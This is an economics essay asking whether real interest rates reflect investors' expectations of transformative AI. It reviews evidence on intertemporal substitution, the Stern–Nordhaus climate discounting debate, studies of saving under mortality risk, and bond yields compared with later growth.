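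Metaculus has a question that is much closer to the definition of aligned TAI. It asks in which year world output will first be at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. By June 2026, 144 people had answered it, compared with more than 1,900 for the question about general AI.

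## How willing people are to shift consumption over time

Chow and colleagues' calibration uses an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1, but they note that economists usually choose a value between 0.2 and 2. The choice matters a great deal when growth is certain. Ten extra percentage points of growth raise the interest rate by 5 points if the EIS is 2, 10 points if it is 1, and 20 points if it is 0.5.

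Economists estimate the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) from how much households shift their spending over time when interest rates differ. The consumption-smoothing argument uses the same relationship in reverse, to infer the interest rate from a given growth rate. If spending responds only weakly to interest rates, growth must therefore have a large effect on them. This is because people who strongly prefer steady consumption want to borrow heavily when they expect to be richer, and only a very high interest rate stops them.

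### Consumption growth and interest rates in US data

The most direct way to estimate the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) is to check whether consumption grows faster when people expect higher returns. *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (Hall 1988) did this with US data going back to the 1920s. Households plan their consumption growth around the real return they expect, and surprises make actual growth differ from the plan. If nobody can predict the surprises, the slope of a regression of consumption growth on expected returns equals the EIS.

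Averages over five-year periods suggest the slope is small. In most of these periods consumption grew by a little under 3% a year, while the after-tax real return on Treasury bills (short-term government debt) ranged from -5% to +5%. Using a survey of economists to measure expected returns, Hall estimated an EIS of 0.07 from returns on shares, with a standard error of 0.05. His estimates from Treasury bills and savings accounts were around 0.3, but their standard errors were about as large as the estimates. A longer series of Treasury bill returns, starting in 1924, gave -0.4. A negative EIS makes no sense in the theory, and Hall took the result only as a sign that the data do not support a clearly positive value. He concluded that the EIS is unlikely to be much above 0.1.

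Earlier researchers had estimated an EIS near 1, and Hall got 0.98 when he used their method on monthly data up to 1978. He objected to their use of last period's consumption growth to predict returns. Published consumption figures are averages over a month or a year, so an unexpected rise in consumption halfway through one period raises measured growth in both that period and the next. Using last period's growth as a predictor therefore confuses unexpected changes in consumption with planned ones. After correcting for this and adding five years of data, he got -0.03, but the standard error of 0.38 doesn't rule out a moderate EIS.

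A bigger problem is that interest rates do not move at random. Between 1931 and 1935, real rates were high and consumption fell slightly, but the Depression contributed heavily to both. Episodes like this lower the estimated response of consumption growth to interest rates, even if households would respond strongly to a change in the interest rate alone. The estimate also depends on which interest rate is used. *Capital, Interest, and Aggregate Intertemporal Substitution* calculates the return on capital from US national accounts and finds that consumption growth responds to it, but has no significant correlation with the return on any particular financial asset. This makes a higher EIS more plausible, but it also makes it harder to infer growth expectations from government bonds.

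### British mortgage thresholds

Best, Cloyne and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches*, used differences in interest rates that have little to do with the state of the economy. British banks charge a higher rate on the whole mortgage once the loan exceeds certain fractions of the home's value, such as 75%, 80% or 85%. At 80%, the rate jumps by almost half a percentage point.

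Suppose someone with a £200,000 home wants to borrow £162,000. If she borrows £160,000 instead, she has £2,000 less to spend today but saves roughly £800 a year in interest until the initial rate expires, usually after two to five years. The number of people who choose the smaller loan depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). Best and colleagues studied more than 550,000 mortgages taken out between 2008 and 2014. The borrowers were refinancing homes they already owned, so the size of the loan did not depend on which home they wanted to buy.

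Many loans were just below a threshold, which shows that borrowers respond to interest rates. But many others were well above a threshold. In a simulation with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1, nobody borrows more than 70% of the home's value except exactly at a threshold. The EIS has to be about 0.1 to match the actual pattern.

Some borrowers may not have noticed the thresholds. Best and colleagues estimated how many by counting loans only slightly above a threshold, where a borrower pays much more interest for very little extra money. Their estimate of the EIS was still small after they corrected for inattention, and also when they used a more realistic model in which households face uncertainty and limits on borrowing.

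This is better evidence about mortgage borrowers than Hall's regressions, but it may not apply to the investors who set bond prices. An EIS of 0.1 means η is 10, so the Ramsey rule would predict a real interest rate of about 19% with growth of 1.8% a year and no prospect of TAI. Either the investors who set bond prices have a higher EIS, or the rule leaves out something important.

### Values chosen to fit asset prices

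Financial economists often use an EIS above 1 because lower values make it hard to explain share prices and interest rates together. Bansal and Yaron (2004) use 1.5 in *Risks for the Long Run*. In their model, expected growth changes slowly and uncertainty rises and falls. They chose the EIS, along with the model's other values, to reproduce US asset prices since 1929 rather than estimating it from households' choices.

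Their model also needs the EIS to be independent of risk aversion, but η determines both in the utility function used so far. Hall pointed out that linking the two becomes implausible when the EIS is near zero, because people would then have to be almost infinitely averse to risk.

Epstein–Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, use a separate number for risk aversion, written γ here. The household first converts its uncertain future into a certainty equivalent X, the guaranteed level of future wellbeing that it would accept in exchange. It then weighs X against consumption today:

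X = (E[V₁^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

V₀ = [ (1 − β)C₀^(1−η) + βX^(1−η) ]^(1/(1−η))

Here V₀ is wellbeing from today onwards, V₁ is wellbeing from next year onwards, and β is 1/(1 + ρ). Risk aversion γ appears only in the first equation, while η determines how the household trades consumption today against consumption in the future. If nothing is uncertain, X equals V₁ whatever γ is, and the interest rate is again ρ + ηg. When γ equals η, the household behaves as it did in the earlier sections.

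In the version of Bansal and Yaron's model with constant uncertainty, raising risk aversion (γ) from 7.5 to 10 moves the safe real rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points, while raising the EIS from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers it from about 4.8% to 1.6% or less. The actual average safe rate was 0.9%. Raising γ mainly affects the extra return on shares, which rises from 2.7% to 4.2% when the EIS is 1.5.

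They also argue that Hall's method underestimates the EIS. Changes in uncertainty move the safe rate through precautionary saving, so many changes in the rate have no matching change in growth. A regression that ignores uncertainty therefore estimates too small a slope.

The figure of 1.5 deserves less weight if the model is wrong. Beeler and Campbell report that changes in US consumption growth are less persistent than the model requires. The model may also need a high EIS only because it omits some other reason why safe rates are low.

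### What the literature finds on average

*Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2013) collects 2,735 estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from 169 published studies covering 104 countries. The mean is 0.5, or 0.7 if every study is weighted equally. About half of the estimates are for the US, where the mean is 0.6. The mean is 0.9 for Japan, 0.5 for the UK and 0.1 for Sweden, but estimates for the same country vary widely between studies.

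Richer countries tend to have a higher EIS, as do countries where more people own shares. In Havranek and colleagues' main specification, a stock market participation rate ten percentage points higher is associated with an EIS 0.24 higher. Within countries, studies of rich people or asset holders find values about 0.2 higher than other studies. Poor households spend more of their income on necessities, which they can't easily postpone, and people who own no financial assets have less reason to follow interest rates. Since wealthy investors influence bond prices more, their EIS matters more for the argument than the average household's.

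The published averages are probably too high. *Measuring intertemporal substitution* (2015) examines the same number of estimates and studies and finds strong selective reporting. A researcher who gets a negative EIS knows something is wrong and may try another method, but an estimate that is too high by the same amount gives no such warning. According to the paper, selective reporting raises the mean by about 0.5. Once corrected, estimates from economy-wide data average zero. Best and colleagues cite a corrected range of 0.3 to 0.4 for the literature, which presumably reflects studies of individual households.

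An EIS of 0.3 to 0.4 corresponds to an η of about 2.5 to 3.3, well above the 1 that Chow and colleagues use. A higher η would strengthen the argument, though 1 might still be reasonable for bond investors if the wealthy are more willing to shift consumption over time.

### How much the EIS matters when TAI is only possible

The EIS matters much less in the calibration than it does when growth is certain. The table applies the bond-price formula from the previous section to the 2023 arrival probabilities, assuming a 15% chance that TAI is unaligned. All rates are continuously compounded, which is why the 30-year effect for an η of 1 is 2.9 points instead of 3.0.

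| EIS | η | Effect of ten extra points of certain growth (points) | TAI effect on the 30-year yield (points) | TAI effect on the ten-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The effect on the 30-year yield cannot exceed the average arrival probability of 3.4% a year, however high η is. Futures with aligned TAI account for a quarter of the bond's price when η is 0.5 and only 13% when η is 1, so raising η above 1 adds little to the effect.

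The EIS matters more for a ten-year bond because people have had less time to get rich when the bond pays out. It also matters more if TAI has a smaller effect on growth. If aligned TAI brought growth of only 5% a year and there were no risk of extinction, the TAI effect on the 30-year yield would be 0.5 percentage points for an η of 0.5, 0.9 for an η of 1 and 1.5 for an η of 2.

### From small changes to explosive growth

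None of these estimates come from economies growing by 30% a year. The mortgage study does include large returns, since a borrower who gives up £2,000 to save £800 a year earns about 40% a year on that money for as long as the lower rate lasts. But she is shifting only a few thousand pounds of spending, whereas a decade of 30% growth would make her almost fourteen times richer. If η stays constant, that growth would reduce the marginal utility of consumption to about a quarter of its current level when η is 0.5, 1/14 when η is 1, and 1/190 when η is 2.

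Some evidence suggests that η is not constant. Havranek and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Thomas Crossley and Hamish Low that rejects a constant EIS, and the higher EIS values among rich people suggest that η falls as consumption rises. Suppose that half of a household's current consumption is necessities, and that its marginal utility is one divided by whatever it consumes beyond them. Its η is 2 today but approaches 1 as the household gets richer and necessities matter less. After a decade of 30% growth, its marginal utility is 1/27 of today's, compared with 1/190 if η stayed at 2. If everyone expected that growth for certain, it would add 33 percentage points to the ten-year rate instead of 52.

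An error of this size hardly matters for the calibration, because the TAI effect on the 30-year yield is 2.9 percentage points with an η of 1 and 3.2 with an η of 2. The effect would fall to 1.5 points only if η were about 0.2, which is an EIS of 5. The highest EIS that Havranek and colleagues mention in their examples of economists' models is 2.

### Risk aversion and a chance of TAI

The calculations for possible TAI assume that risk aversion (γ) equals the inverse of the EIS (η). If the two differ, the EIS alone determines how growth affects interest rates when people are sure of that growth. When people think TAI is possible but not certain, risk aversion also matters, and it can remove most of the effect.

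Someone with a 10% chance of inheriting a fortune might save less for retirement. But if she is very cautious, she plans as if the inheritance will not come and saves as much as before. A very cautious household treats a chance of aligned TAI the same way.

To see how strong this effect is, take a bond that pays at a single future date. Let p be the probability that TAI has not arrived by then, and c the household's consumption in that case relative to today. Suppose that aligned TAI would make everyone so rich that the bond's payment is worthless to them. If γ is well above 1, the possible boom adds almost nothing to the average that defines X, which leaves

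X = c × p^(−1/(γ−1))

With a 10% chance of TAI and a γ of 10, the certainty equivalent is only about 1% higher than consumption without TAI. The bond's price is its price without TAI multiplied by

p^((η−1)/(γ−1))

When γ equals η, the exponent is 1 and the price falls in proportion to the chance of TAI, as before. When η is 1 and γ is 10, the exponent is zero and the price does not change. With Bansal and Yaron's values (an EIS of 1.5 and a γ of 10), the price rises, so a chance of aligned TAI would slightly *lower* the interest rate.

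Even moderate risk aversion greatly reduces how much the chance of rapid growth raises yields. In the earlier example of a ten-year bond and a 10% chance of a decade of 30% growth, the yield rises by one percentage point if both η and γ are 1, but by only 0.1 points if γ is 2. The risk of extinction works like time preference, so its effect doesn't depend on γ. With the 2023 probabilities, an η of 1 and a γ of 10, the prospect of TAI would raise the 30-year yield by only about half a point, almost all of it from the risk of extinction.

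If η is larger than γ and both are above 1, the exponent is instead greater than 1, and the interest rate rises by more than the yearly arrival probability. This would happen if the mortgage study's estimate of the EIS were right and people had a risk aversion of, say, 5. It is hard to tell from the EIS literature which case is more realistic, because only about 5% of the estimates that Havranek and colleagues collected separate the EIS from risk aversion.

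## The same formula in climate policy

Climate economists argued over the Ramsey rule long before anyone applied it to AI. The Stern Review, a study led by the economist Nicholas Stern and published by the British government in 2006, called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, at a cost of about 1% of output a year. Most economists who had modelled the problem wanted modest cuts first and steeper ones later.

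Much of the disagreement came from the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits to compare them with costs today. Both sides calculated it with r = ρ + ηg but disagreed about which values to use in the formula.

### What a trillion dollars of damage is worth today

Stern set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, and expected consumption per person to grow by about 1.3% a year. Those values give a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built some of the first economic models of climate change, preferred a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With growth of 2%, his rate is 5.5%.

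Suppose that warming will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Its value today is

Stern: $1 trillion / 1.014¹⁰⁰ = $249 billion

Nordhaus: $1 trillion / 1.055¹⁰⁰ = $4.7 billion

Preventing the damage is worth about 50 times as much with Stern's values as with Nordhaus's. The table goes from Stern's values to Nordhaus's in steps.

| Values | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
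|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's ρ and η | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, blamed Stern's conclusions mainly on the near-zero ρ, but the choice of η matters about as much. The assumed growth rate matters too. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, which his ρ and η give if growth slows to 1.5%. At that rate, the damage is worth $12 billion today.

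In most climate models, damage is a share of output, so a richer world loses more. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, compares paying 1% of output now with avoiding a loss of 5% of output in 100 years. The comparison depends on r − g, which equals ρ + (η − 1)g. When η is 1, growth cancels out, leaving only ρ. The benefit is 4.5 times the cost with Stern's values, but about a tenth of the cost with a ρ of 2%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, values Weitzman thinks most economists would find reasonable.

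Nordhaus gave an extreme example of what a tiny ρ implies. Suppose a flaw in the climate system will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to prevent it. That figure looks too high. With ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, the endless losses add up to 10% of one year's consumption, and discounting over the wait until 2200 reduces this to about 8%, which is still a huge amount to pay to avoid an unnoticeable loss.

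### Ethical choices or facts about behaviour

Stern treated ρ and η as ethical choices, an approach economists call prescriptive. In his view, a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever she is born, so a government shouldn't discount it just because it comes later. η then expresses how much more a society should care about an extra dollar for the poor than for the rich, including richer people in the future.

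On the descriptive reading, which Nordhaus defended, ρ and η have to fit observed interest rates and saving. A government that can earn 5.5% elsewhere can turn $4.7 billion into $1 trillion in 100 years, enough to pay for the damage in the example, so spending $249 billion to prevent that damage would be a waste. This assumes that somebody keeps the money invested for a century and gives it to the people who suffer the damage.

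Weitzman tests the values against saving. If a household saves a fraction s of the return on its wealth, counting future wages as part of that wealth, its consumption grows at a rate of sr. Putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

At an interest rate of 5.5%, a household with Nordhaus's values would save 36% of its income, and one with Stern's values would save 98%, which no household does. Stern could answer that his values describe how a government should treat future generations, regardless of what people do with their own money. Weitzman grants that this answer may have some merit but considers it a weak basis for such drastic policy advice.

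The prescriptive reading can also support a higher ρ. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn point to a tradition going back to David Hume in which people may give more weight to those close to them, which would justify discounting the wellbeing of future generations. Nordhaus adds that a society that wanted to help its poorest generation would consume more now, since later generations will probably be richer.

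The descriptive reading does not always lead to a high rate either, because there are many market rates to choose from. Weitzman puts the average real return at about 7% on shares and 1% on short-term US government debt. William Cline, who made a case much like Stern's in 1992, noted that his own rate of 1.5% was close to the return on government debt. Nordhaus objected that this was the wrong comparison. He argued that if climate damage is proportional to output, preventing it brings the largest benefit when the economy does well, as owning shares does, so it should have to earn a similar return.

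Weitzman doubts that the link is so close. Warming will mostly harm farming, coasts and natural landscapes, and these losses may have little to do with how fast the rest of the economy grows. If half of the benefit of cutting emissions moves with the economy and half is independent of it, the right discount rate over a century is 1.7%, close to Stern's.

### Extinction in Stern's discount rate

Stern's ρ of 0.1% reflected the risk of human extinction. He thought the only good reason to discount future wellbeing was that future people might not exist. In the notation used for the risk of death, he set pure time preference to zero and the yearly extinction risk m to 0.1%, which implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. Nordhaus complained that Stern had barely justified the 0.1% figure.

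The TAI forecast that Chow and colleagues used implies a much higher yearly risk of extinction, between 0.3% and 0.6%. If Stern had used 0.5%, his discount rate would have been 1.8%, and the $1 trillion of damage would have been worth $168 billion instead of $249 billion.

### Why the rate should fall with the horizon

Suppose we think the right discount rate is equally likely to be 6% or 1.4%. Weitzman shows that the average of the two, 3.7%, is the wrong rate for the distant future. A dollar in 100 years is worth a quarter of a cent today at 6% and 25 cents at 1.4%. The average value is about 12 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1%.

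The same uncertainty gives a rate of 3.0% for a payment in 30 years and 1.6% for one in 300 years. The longer the wait, the less the high rate contributes to the average value, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate we consider possible. This is also why a 10% chance of a boom raised the ten-year yield so little in the earlier example. Weitzman concluded that Stern's low rate might be more right than wrong, though not for Stern's reasons. He also thought the better argument for cutting emissions was insurance against a small chance of ruin.

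The economist Christian Gollier bases his argument for falling rates on precautionary saving. As Drupp and colleagues present it, his formula is

r = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

where g is average growth and σ is its standard deviation. This is the formula for uncertain growth from earlier, rewritten to use average growth instead of the average of log growth. Gollier estimates that the last term lowers the rate by one percentage point on average around the world. With an η of 2, that would take a standard deviation of almost six percentage points. With Weitzman's figure of two points, the reduction is only 0.12 points. As with long bonds, it increases with the horizon only if changes in growth persist.

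### What experts and governments use

Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting which rate governments should use for very long projects. The median answer was 2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but 92% of the economists said they would be comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. The median ρ was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own ρ, η and growth forecast into the Ramsey rule, the result often differed widely from the rate that expert recommended. Some experts had adjusted their rates for uncertainty, and others for fairness or the rising value of nature. Drupp and colleagues asked what governments should do, so their results provide little evidence about how investors price bonds.

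Britain switched from a descriptive approach to a mainly prescriptive one in 2003. Until then, the Treasury had based its discount rate on private-sector returns. It adopted a rate of 3.5%, which is now the sum of a ρ of 0.5%, an η of 1 multiplied by growth of 2%, and 1% for catastrophic risk. According to HM Treasury, the rate falls to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), commissioned by the Treasury, recommends 3% for the first 30 years, then 2.5%, and 2.25% after 75 years. It raises η to 1.25, lowers growth to 1.5% and subtracts half a percentage point for rare disasters. This gives a safe rate of 1.875%, which the review rounds up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, including yields of 1.7% to 2.2% on British inflation-linked bonds in June 2026. It adds one percentage point because most public projects pay off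 best when the economy does well.

The existing formula adds a percentage point to the discount rate because a catastrophe might wipe out a project's benefits. Freeman and Groom instead subtract half a point because people who survive a disaster will badly need what the project provides. The AI argument depends on the same distinction between extinction and a disaster that most people survive.

US guidance relies more on market returns. In 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use both 3%, based on government bond yields, and 7%, based on the return on private capital. It replaced these with a single rate of 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. The $1 trillion of damage is worth $52 billion today at 3% and $1.2 billion at 7%, a gap almost as wide as the one between Stern's and Nordhaus's answers.

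### What carries over to AI

Chow and colleagues use the Ramsey rule only to predict what the interest rate would be if investors expected TAI, so ρ has to match how impatient investors are, even if they ought to be more patient. Someone who agrees with Stern that discounting future generations is wrong can therefore still accept the AI argument. The argument also avoids the dispute about shares and government debt, because it is about the yield on safe bonds.

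ρ and η remain hard to fit to data. Nordhaus points out that they can't be chosen independently if they have to match an observed interest rate and growth rate, because a low η requires a high ρ and vice versa. All three pairs below give an interest rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%, but they give very different interest rates when growth is 30%.

| ρ | η | Interest rate at 2% growth | Interest rate at 30% growth |
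|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 61.5% |
| 0% | 2.75 | 5.5% | 82.5% |

The disagreement is much smaller when TAI is only a possibility, because η then has little influence on how much TAI changes the 30-year yield. Time preference cancels out when we subtract the rate without TAI from the rate with it.

Investors' beliefs are harder to infer from the level of a yield. Britain's 30-year real yield was 2.2% in June 2026, and Freeman and Groom expect growth of 1.5%. If η is 1 and ρ is 0.7%, the Ramsey rule explains the whole yield without any chance of TAI. If ρ is zero instead, 0.7 percentage points are unexplained, about what we would see if investors thought there was a one in five chance of TAI within 30 years. Most of the experts Drupp and colleagues surveyed would probably consider either value of ρ reasonable.

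## Whether people who expect to die sooner save less

The extinction half of the argument assumes that people save less if they doubt they will live to spend their savings. Economists can't test this on extinction itself, so they study people whose own chance of dying changes while the rest of the world carries on.

Even for individuals, theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect. Someone who expects to live longer has more years of old age to pay for, which is a reason to save more. But if she also stays healthy and works for longer, she may not need to save as much. And if she was saving in case of a serious illness, a new treatment for that illness could lead her to save less.

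### HIV treatment in Malawi

The best evidence on saving comes from rural Malawi, where free antiretroviral drugs, which slow the progress of AIDS, reached clinics in three districts shortly before 2008. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler compared villagers near these clinics with those further away. They used interviews with the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Distance mattered because patients had to visit the clinic regularly and few people owned cars. In 2006, before the drugs arrived, villagers near the clinics did not save more than the others.

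At that time, only about 20% of the villagers had any savings in cash, a bank account or a savings group. By 2010, living 3.3 km from a clinic instead of 9.1 km raised that share by ten percentage points and the amount saved by about half. Parents who lived closer also spent more on their children's education.

On average, villagers told interviewers they had a 39% risk of dying within five years, although the actual risk for people in their late thirties was about 10%. Living 5.8 km closer to a clinic raised the life expectancy implied by their answers by about six years. Baranov and Kohler calculate that each additional year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, someone who lost 20 years of expected life would save four percentage points less of her income.

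Better health among patients does not explain the extra saving, because villagers without HIV increased their savings at least as much as the whole group. Higher incomes don't seem to explain it either, since people near the clinics reported no higher earnings and spent no more on children's clothes. However, they worried less about AIDS and worked longer on their farms, so some of the extra saving may have come from better mental health. The survey had no question about savings before 2006, which makes it harder to rule out that savings were already growing faster near the clinics. Baranov and Kohler estimated earlier savings from other answers and found no such trend.

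### An experiment that did not change people's expectations

A second study from Malawi doesn't quite support the claim Chow and colleagues cite it for, that people who learn they will live longer invest more in crops and livestock. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, followed 1,481 adults aged 45 and over. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, participants watched three videos explaining that Malawians now live longer, and learned the survival chances of people of their own age and sex. Most had been too pessimistic about their own survival.

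A year later, people in these villages had invested more than the control group in tools, seeds, fertiliser and small livestock. They had not become more optimistic about their own survival, but their estimate of a healthy person's chance of surviving five years had risen by about 6%, from an initial 70%. Ciancio and colleagues suggest that the villagers invested more because they expected other members of their household to live longer and benefit. If this guess is correct, people save partly for those who will outlive them.

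In the published version of the study, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024) suggest that people did not revise their expectations of their own survival because they knew more about their own health than about other people's, and because of traditional beliefs. Investors might react to AI in a similar way, agreeing that it may kill everyone but still saving for retirement as before.

### Schooling and survey evidence

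Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Each child of a parent with the disease usually has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, so comparing children who inherit it with those who don't is close to an experiment. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, found that carriers complete less education and job training. They estimate that a 10% shorter life expectancy reduces college attendance by about 10%. In a 2012 version of the paper, they estimated the effect on completing college at about 4%.

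Chow and colleagues quote a finding from the same research that people who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Some of them may drop out because early symptoms affect their thinking, rather than because they expect to die young.

In Sri Lanka, far fewer women died in pregnancy and childbirth in 1953 than in 1946. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney (2009) studied how this affected girls' schooling, using boys as a comparison group because the change did not lengthen boys' lives. Girls' years of education rose by 3% for every additional year of life expectancy.

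There is less evidence about saving in rich countries. Using US survey data, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were more pessimistic about their survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after controlling for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic status. In their model of lifetime saving with these beliefs, young people's excessive pessimism left them with 10% less at retirement. The survey result is only a correlation, but the Americans surveyed are much more like bond investors than the Malawian farmers are. Those farmers earned about $81 a year from paid work and crop sales.

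*Enhancing Longevity Awareness to Improve Retirement Security* (Hurwitz, Mitchell and Sade, 2021) reports an online experiment that gave people different descriptions of life expectancy and of the risk of living longer than expected. The descriptions made people more interested in saving and in insurance against a long life. This also fits the theory, although people who say they are interested in saving may not actually save more.

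### Heirs, degrees and the market interest rate

When one person dies, someone else inherits her savings. A mother with a 10% chance of dying next year may therefore go on saving for her children. Suppose she values a unit that goes to her heirs at a fraction b of a unit she consumes herself. If m is her own risk of death, her Euler equation is

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) [(1 − m) + bm] u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

For small risks, the interest rate at which she is content with her current saving is about

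r = ρ + ηg + (1 − b)m

The risk of her own death affects her saving as much as the risk of extinction if b is zero, and not at all if b is one. Extinction would also kill her heirs, so that risk counts in full whatever b is. With b at 0.8 and both ρ and g at zero, a 10% risk of her own death raises the rate she requires by 2.0 percentage points, while a 10% risk of extinction raises it by 11.1 points. Studies of individual deaths therefore probably understate how much the prospect of extinction would reduce saving.

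Nobody can inherit a degree, so Baranov and Kohler expect education to respond more strongly to life expectancy than physical assets do. Schooling is therefore a poor guide to how people change their bond holdings when they expect to die early. It is a better guide to how they would respond to the prospect of extinction, which would leave nobody to inherit the bonds either. Even then, it may exaggerate the effect on saving, because a student gives up years of wages for something she can never sell, while a saver who becomes worried can still spend her money later.

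The studies also can't show how far the market interest rate would move. Chow and colleagues acknowledge in their original post that lower saving by individuals doesn't necessarily raise interest rates for the whole economy. A Malawian farmer's savings are too small to affect the rate. If everyone wanted to save less, how much the rate rose would depend on how strongly saving and borrowing respond to interest rates.

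For example, suppose fear of extinction lowers the share of income everyone wants to save by two percentage points, and each extra percentage point of interest raises it by half a point. If borrowers want the same amount whatever the interest rate, the rate must rise by four points to bring saving back to its old level. In practice they would borrow less at a higher rate, so the rise would be smaller. The risk of extinction itself gives them little reason to borrow less, because an entrepreneur who borrows to build a factory would lose it if humanity went extinct but would never have to repay the loan.

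### Disasters that people survive

Expecting a disaster that most people would survive lowers interest rates instead, because people save more as a precaution. The table shows the one-year real rate for various disasters, each with a 10% chance of happening next year, when consumption otherwise grows by 2%. It uses an η of 1 and a ρ of 1%, and assumes that people care only about their own consumption, that everyone has the same chance of dying, and that bonds still pay out after a disaster.

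| What happens in the disaster | One-year real rate |
|---|---|
| No disaster is possible | 3.0% |
| Everyone dies | 14.5% |
| Nobody dies, but consumption falls by half | -6.7% |
| Half of the population dies, and the survivors' consumption falls by half | 2.8% |

In the last row, the two effects almost cancel out. Each person is half as likely to be alive to use her savings, but if she survives, they are worth about twice as much to her. When η is 1, the prospect of a disaster lowers the interest rate if the share of consumption that survivors lose is larger than the share of people who die.

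Someone who fears extinction from AI may also fear lesser catastrophes. If η is 1, a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that consumption falls by half together leave the interest rate almost unchanged. If η is 2, the same two risks lower the rate by about two percentage points. Real rates can therefore be low even when investors fear AI considerably, if they worry enough about disasters they would survive.

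People who expect to survive a disaster such as a war still have little reason to save in bank deposits or government bonds if they think it would destroy the banks and governments that have to repay them.

### Fear of nuclear war

Several researchers studied whether Americans who feared nuclear war saved less during the Cold War. Chow and colleagues say in their original post that those Americans saved less, but in their 2023 draft they say that greater fear went with higher saving.

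The post appears to be right. The draft attributes the positive relationship partly to Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod's 1993 article *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, which is based on a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. Judging by its title, people who became less afraid of war saved more.

The draft also reports positive correlations between fear of war and the US private saving rate over time, citing a 1982 paper by Slemrod and a 1994 paper by Russett and others. Both papers used opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe. The clock shows more minutes to midnight when the danger is lower. If saving rises with the number of minutes, people save less when they are more afraid, which may explain why the draft reversed the sign. The draft does report a negative correlation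 between fear and saving in Slemrod's 1990 comparison of 19 rich countries.

These results fit the claim that people save less when they expect to die, but they are weak evidence for it. People who fear war may differ from others in ways that also affect their saving, and 19 countries are too few to separate the effect of fear from the effects of pensions, taxes and age. A nuclear war might also leave many survivors, in which case theory does not predict whether fear should raise or lower saving. If fear does lower saving, it may be because people expect their savings to be worthless after a war rather than because they expect to die.

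Research on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis has looked at share prices instead. According to Chow and colleagues, a 2021 study by Finer found that shares fell more in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Fear of extinction can't explain that difference, since extinction would have made all shares equally worthless. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) studied daily share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico during the crisis and concluded that investors saw very little risk that nuclear weapons would be used.

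## Whether faster expected growth has gone with higher real rates

Growth prospects vary between countries and from year to year, so economists can test the growth half of the argument directly on market interest rates. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues compared real yields with both the growth that followed and the growth that professional forecasters expected at the time.

### Real yields and later growth in four countries

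The first comparison is between the real yield on inflation-linked bonds, measured on the last trading day of each year, and average GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The data begin in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US.

Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The fitted line for ten-year bonds forecasts growth of 2.6% a year from the US yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% from the UK yield of -0.2%. A yield one percentage point higher therefore goes with growth about one point higher, as the Ramsey rule predicts when η is 1. Chow and colleagues warn against taking these forecasts seriously.

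The data provide less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. At the end of 2022, only yields from 2012 or earlier had a full decade of growth after them. That leaves the four countries with 82 yearly pairs of a yield and the growth rate over the next decade, but consecutive pairs for the same country share nine of their ten years of growth. The data include only ten non-overlapping decades, and the four economies often boom and slump together.

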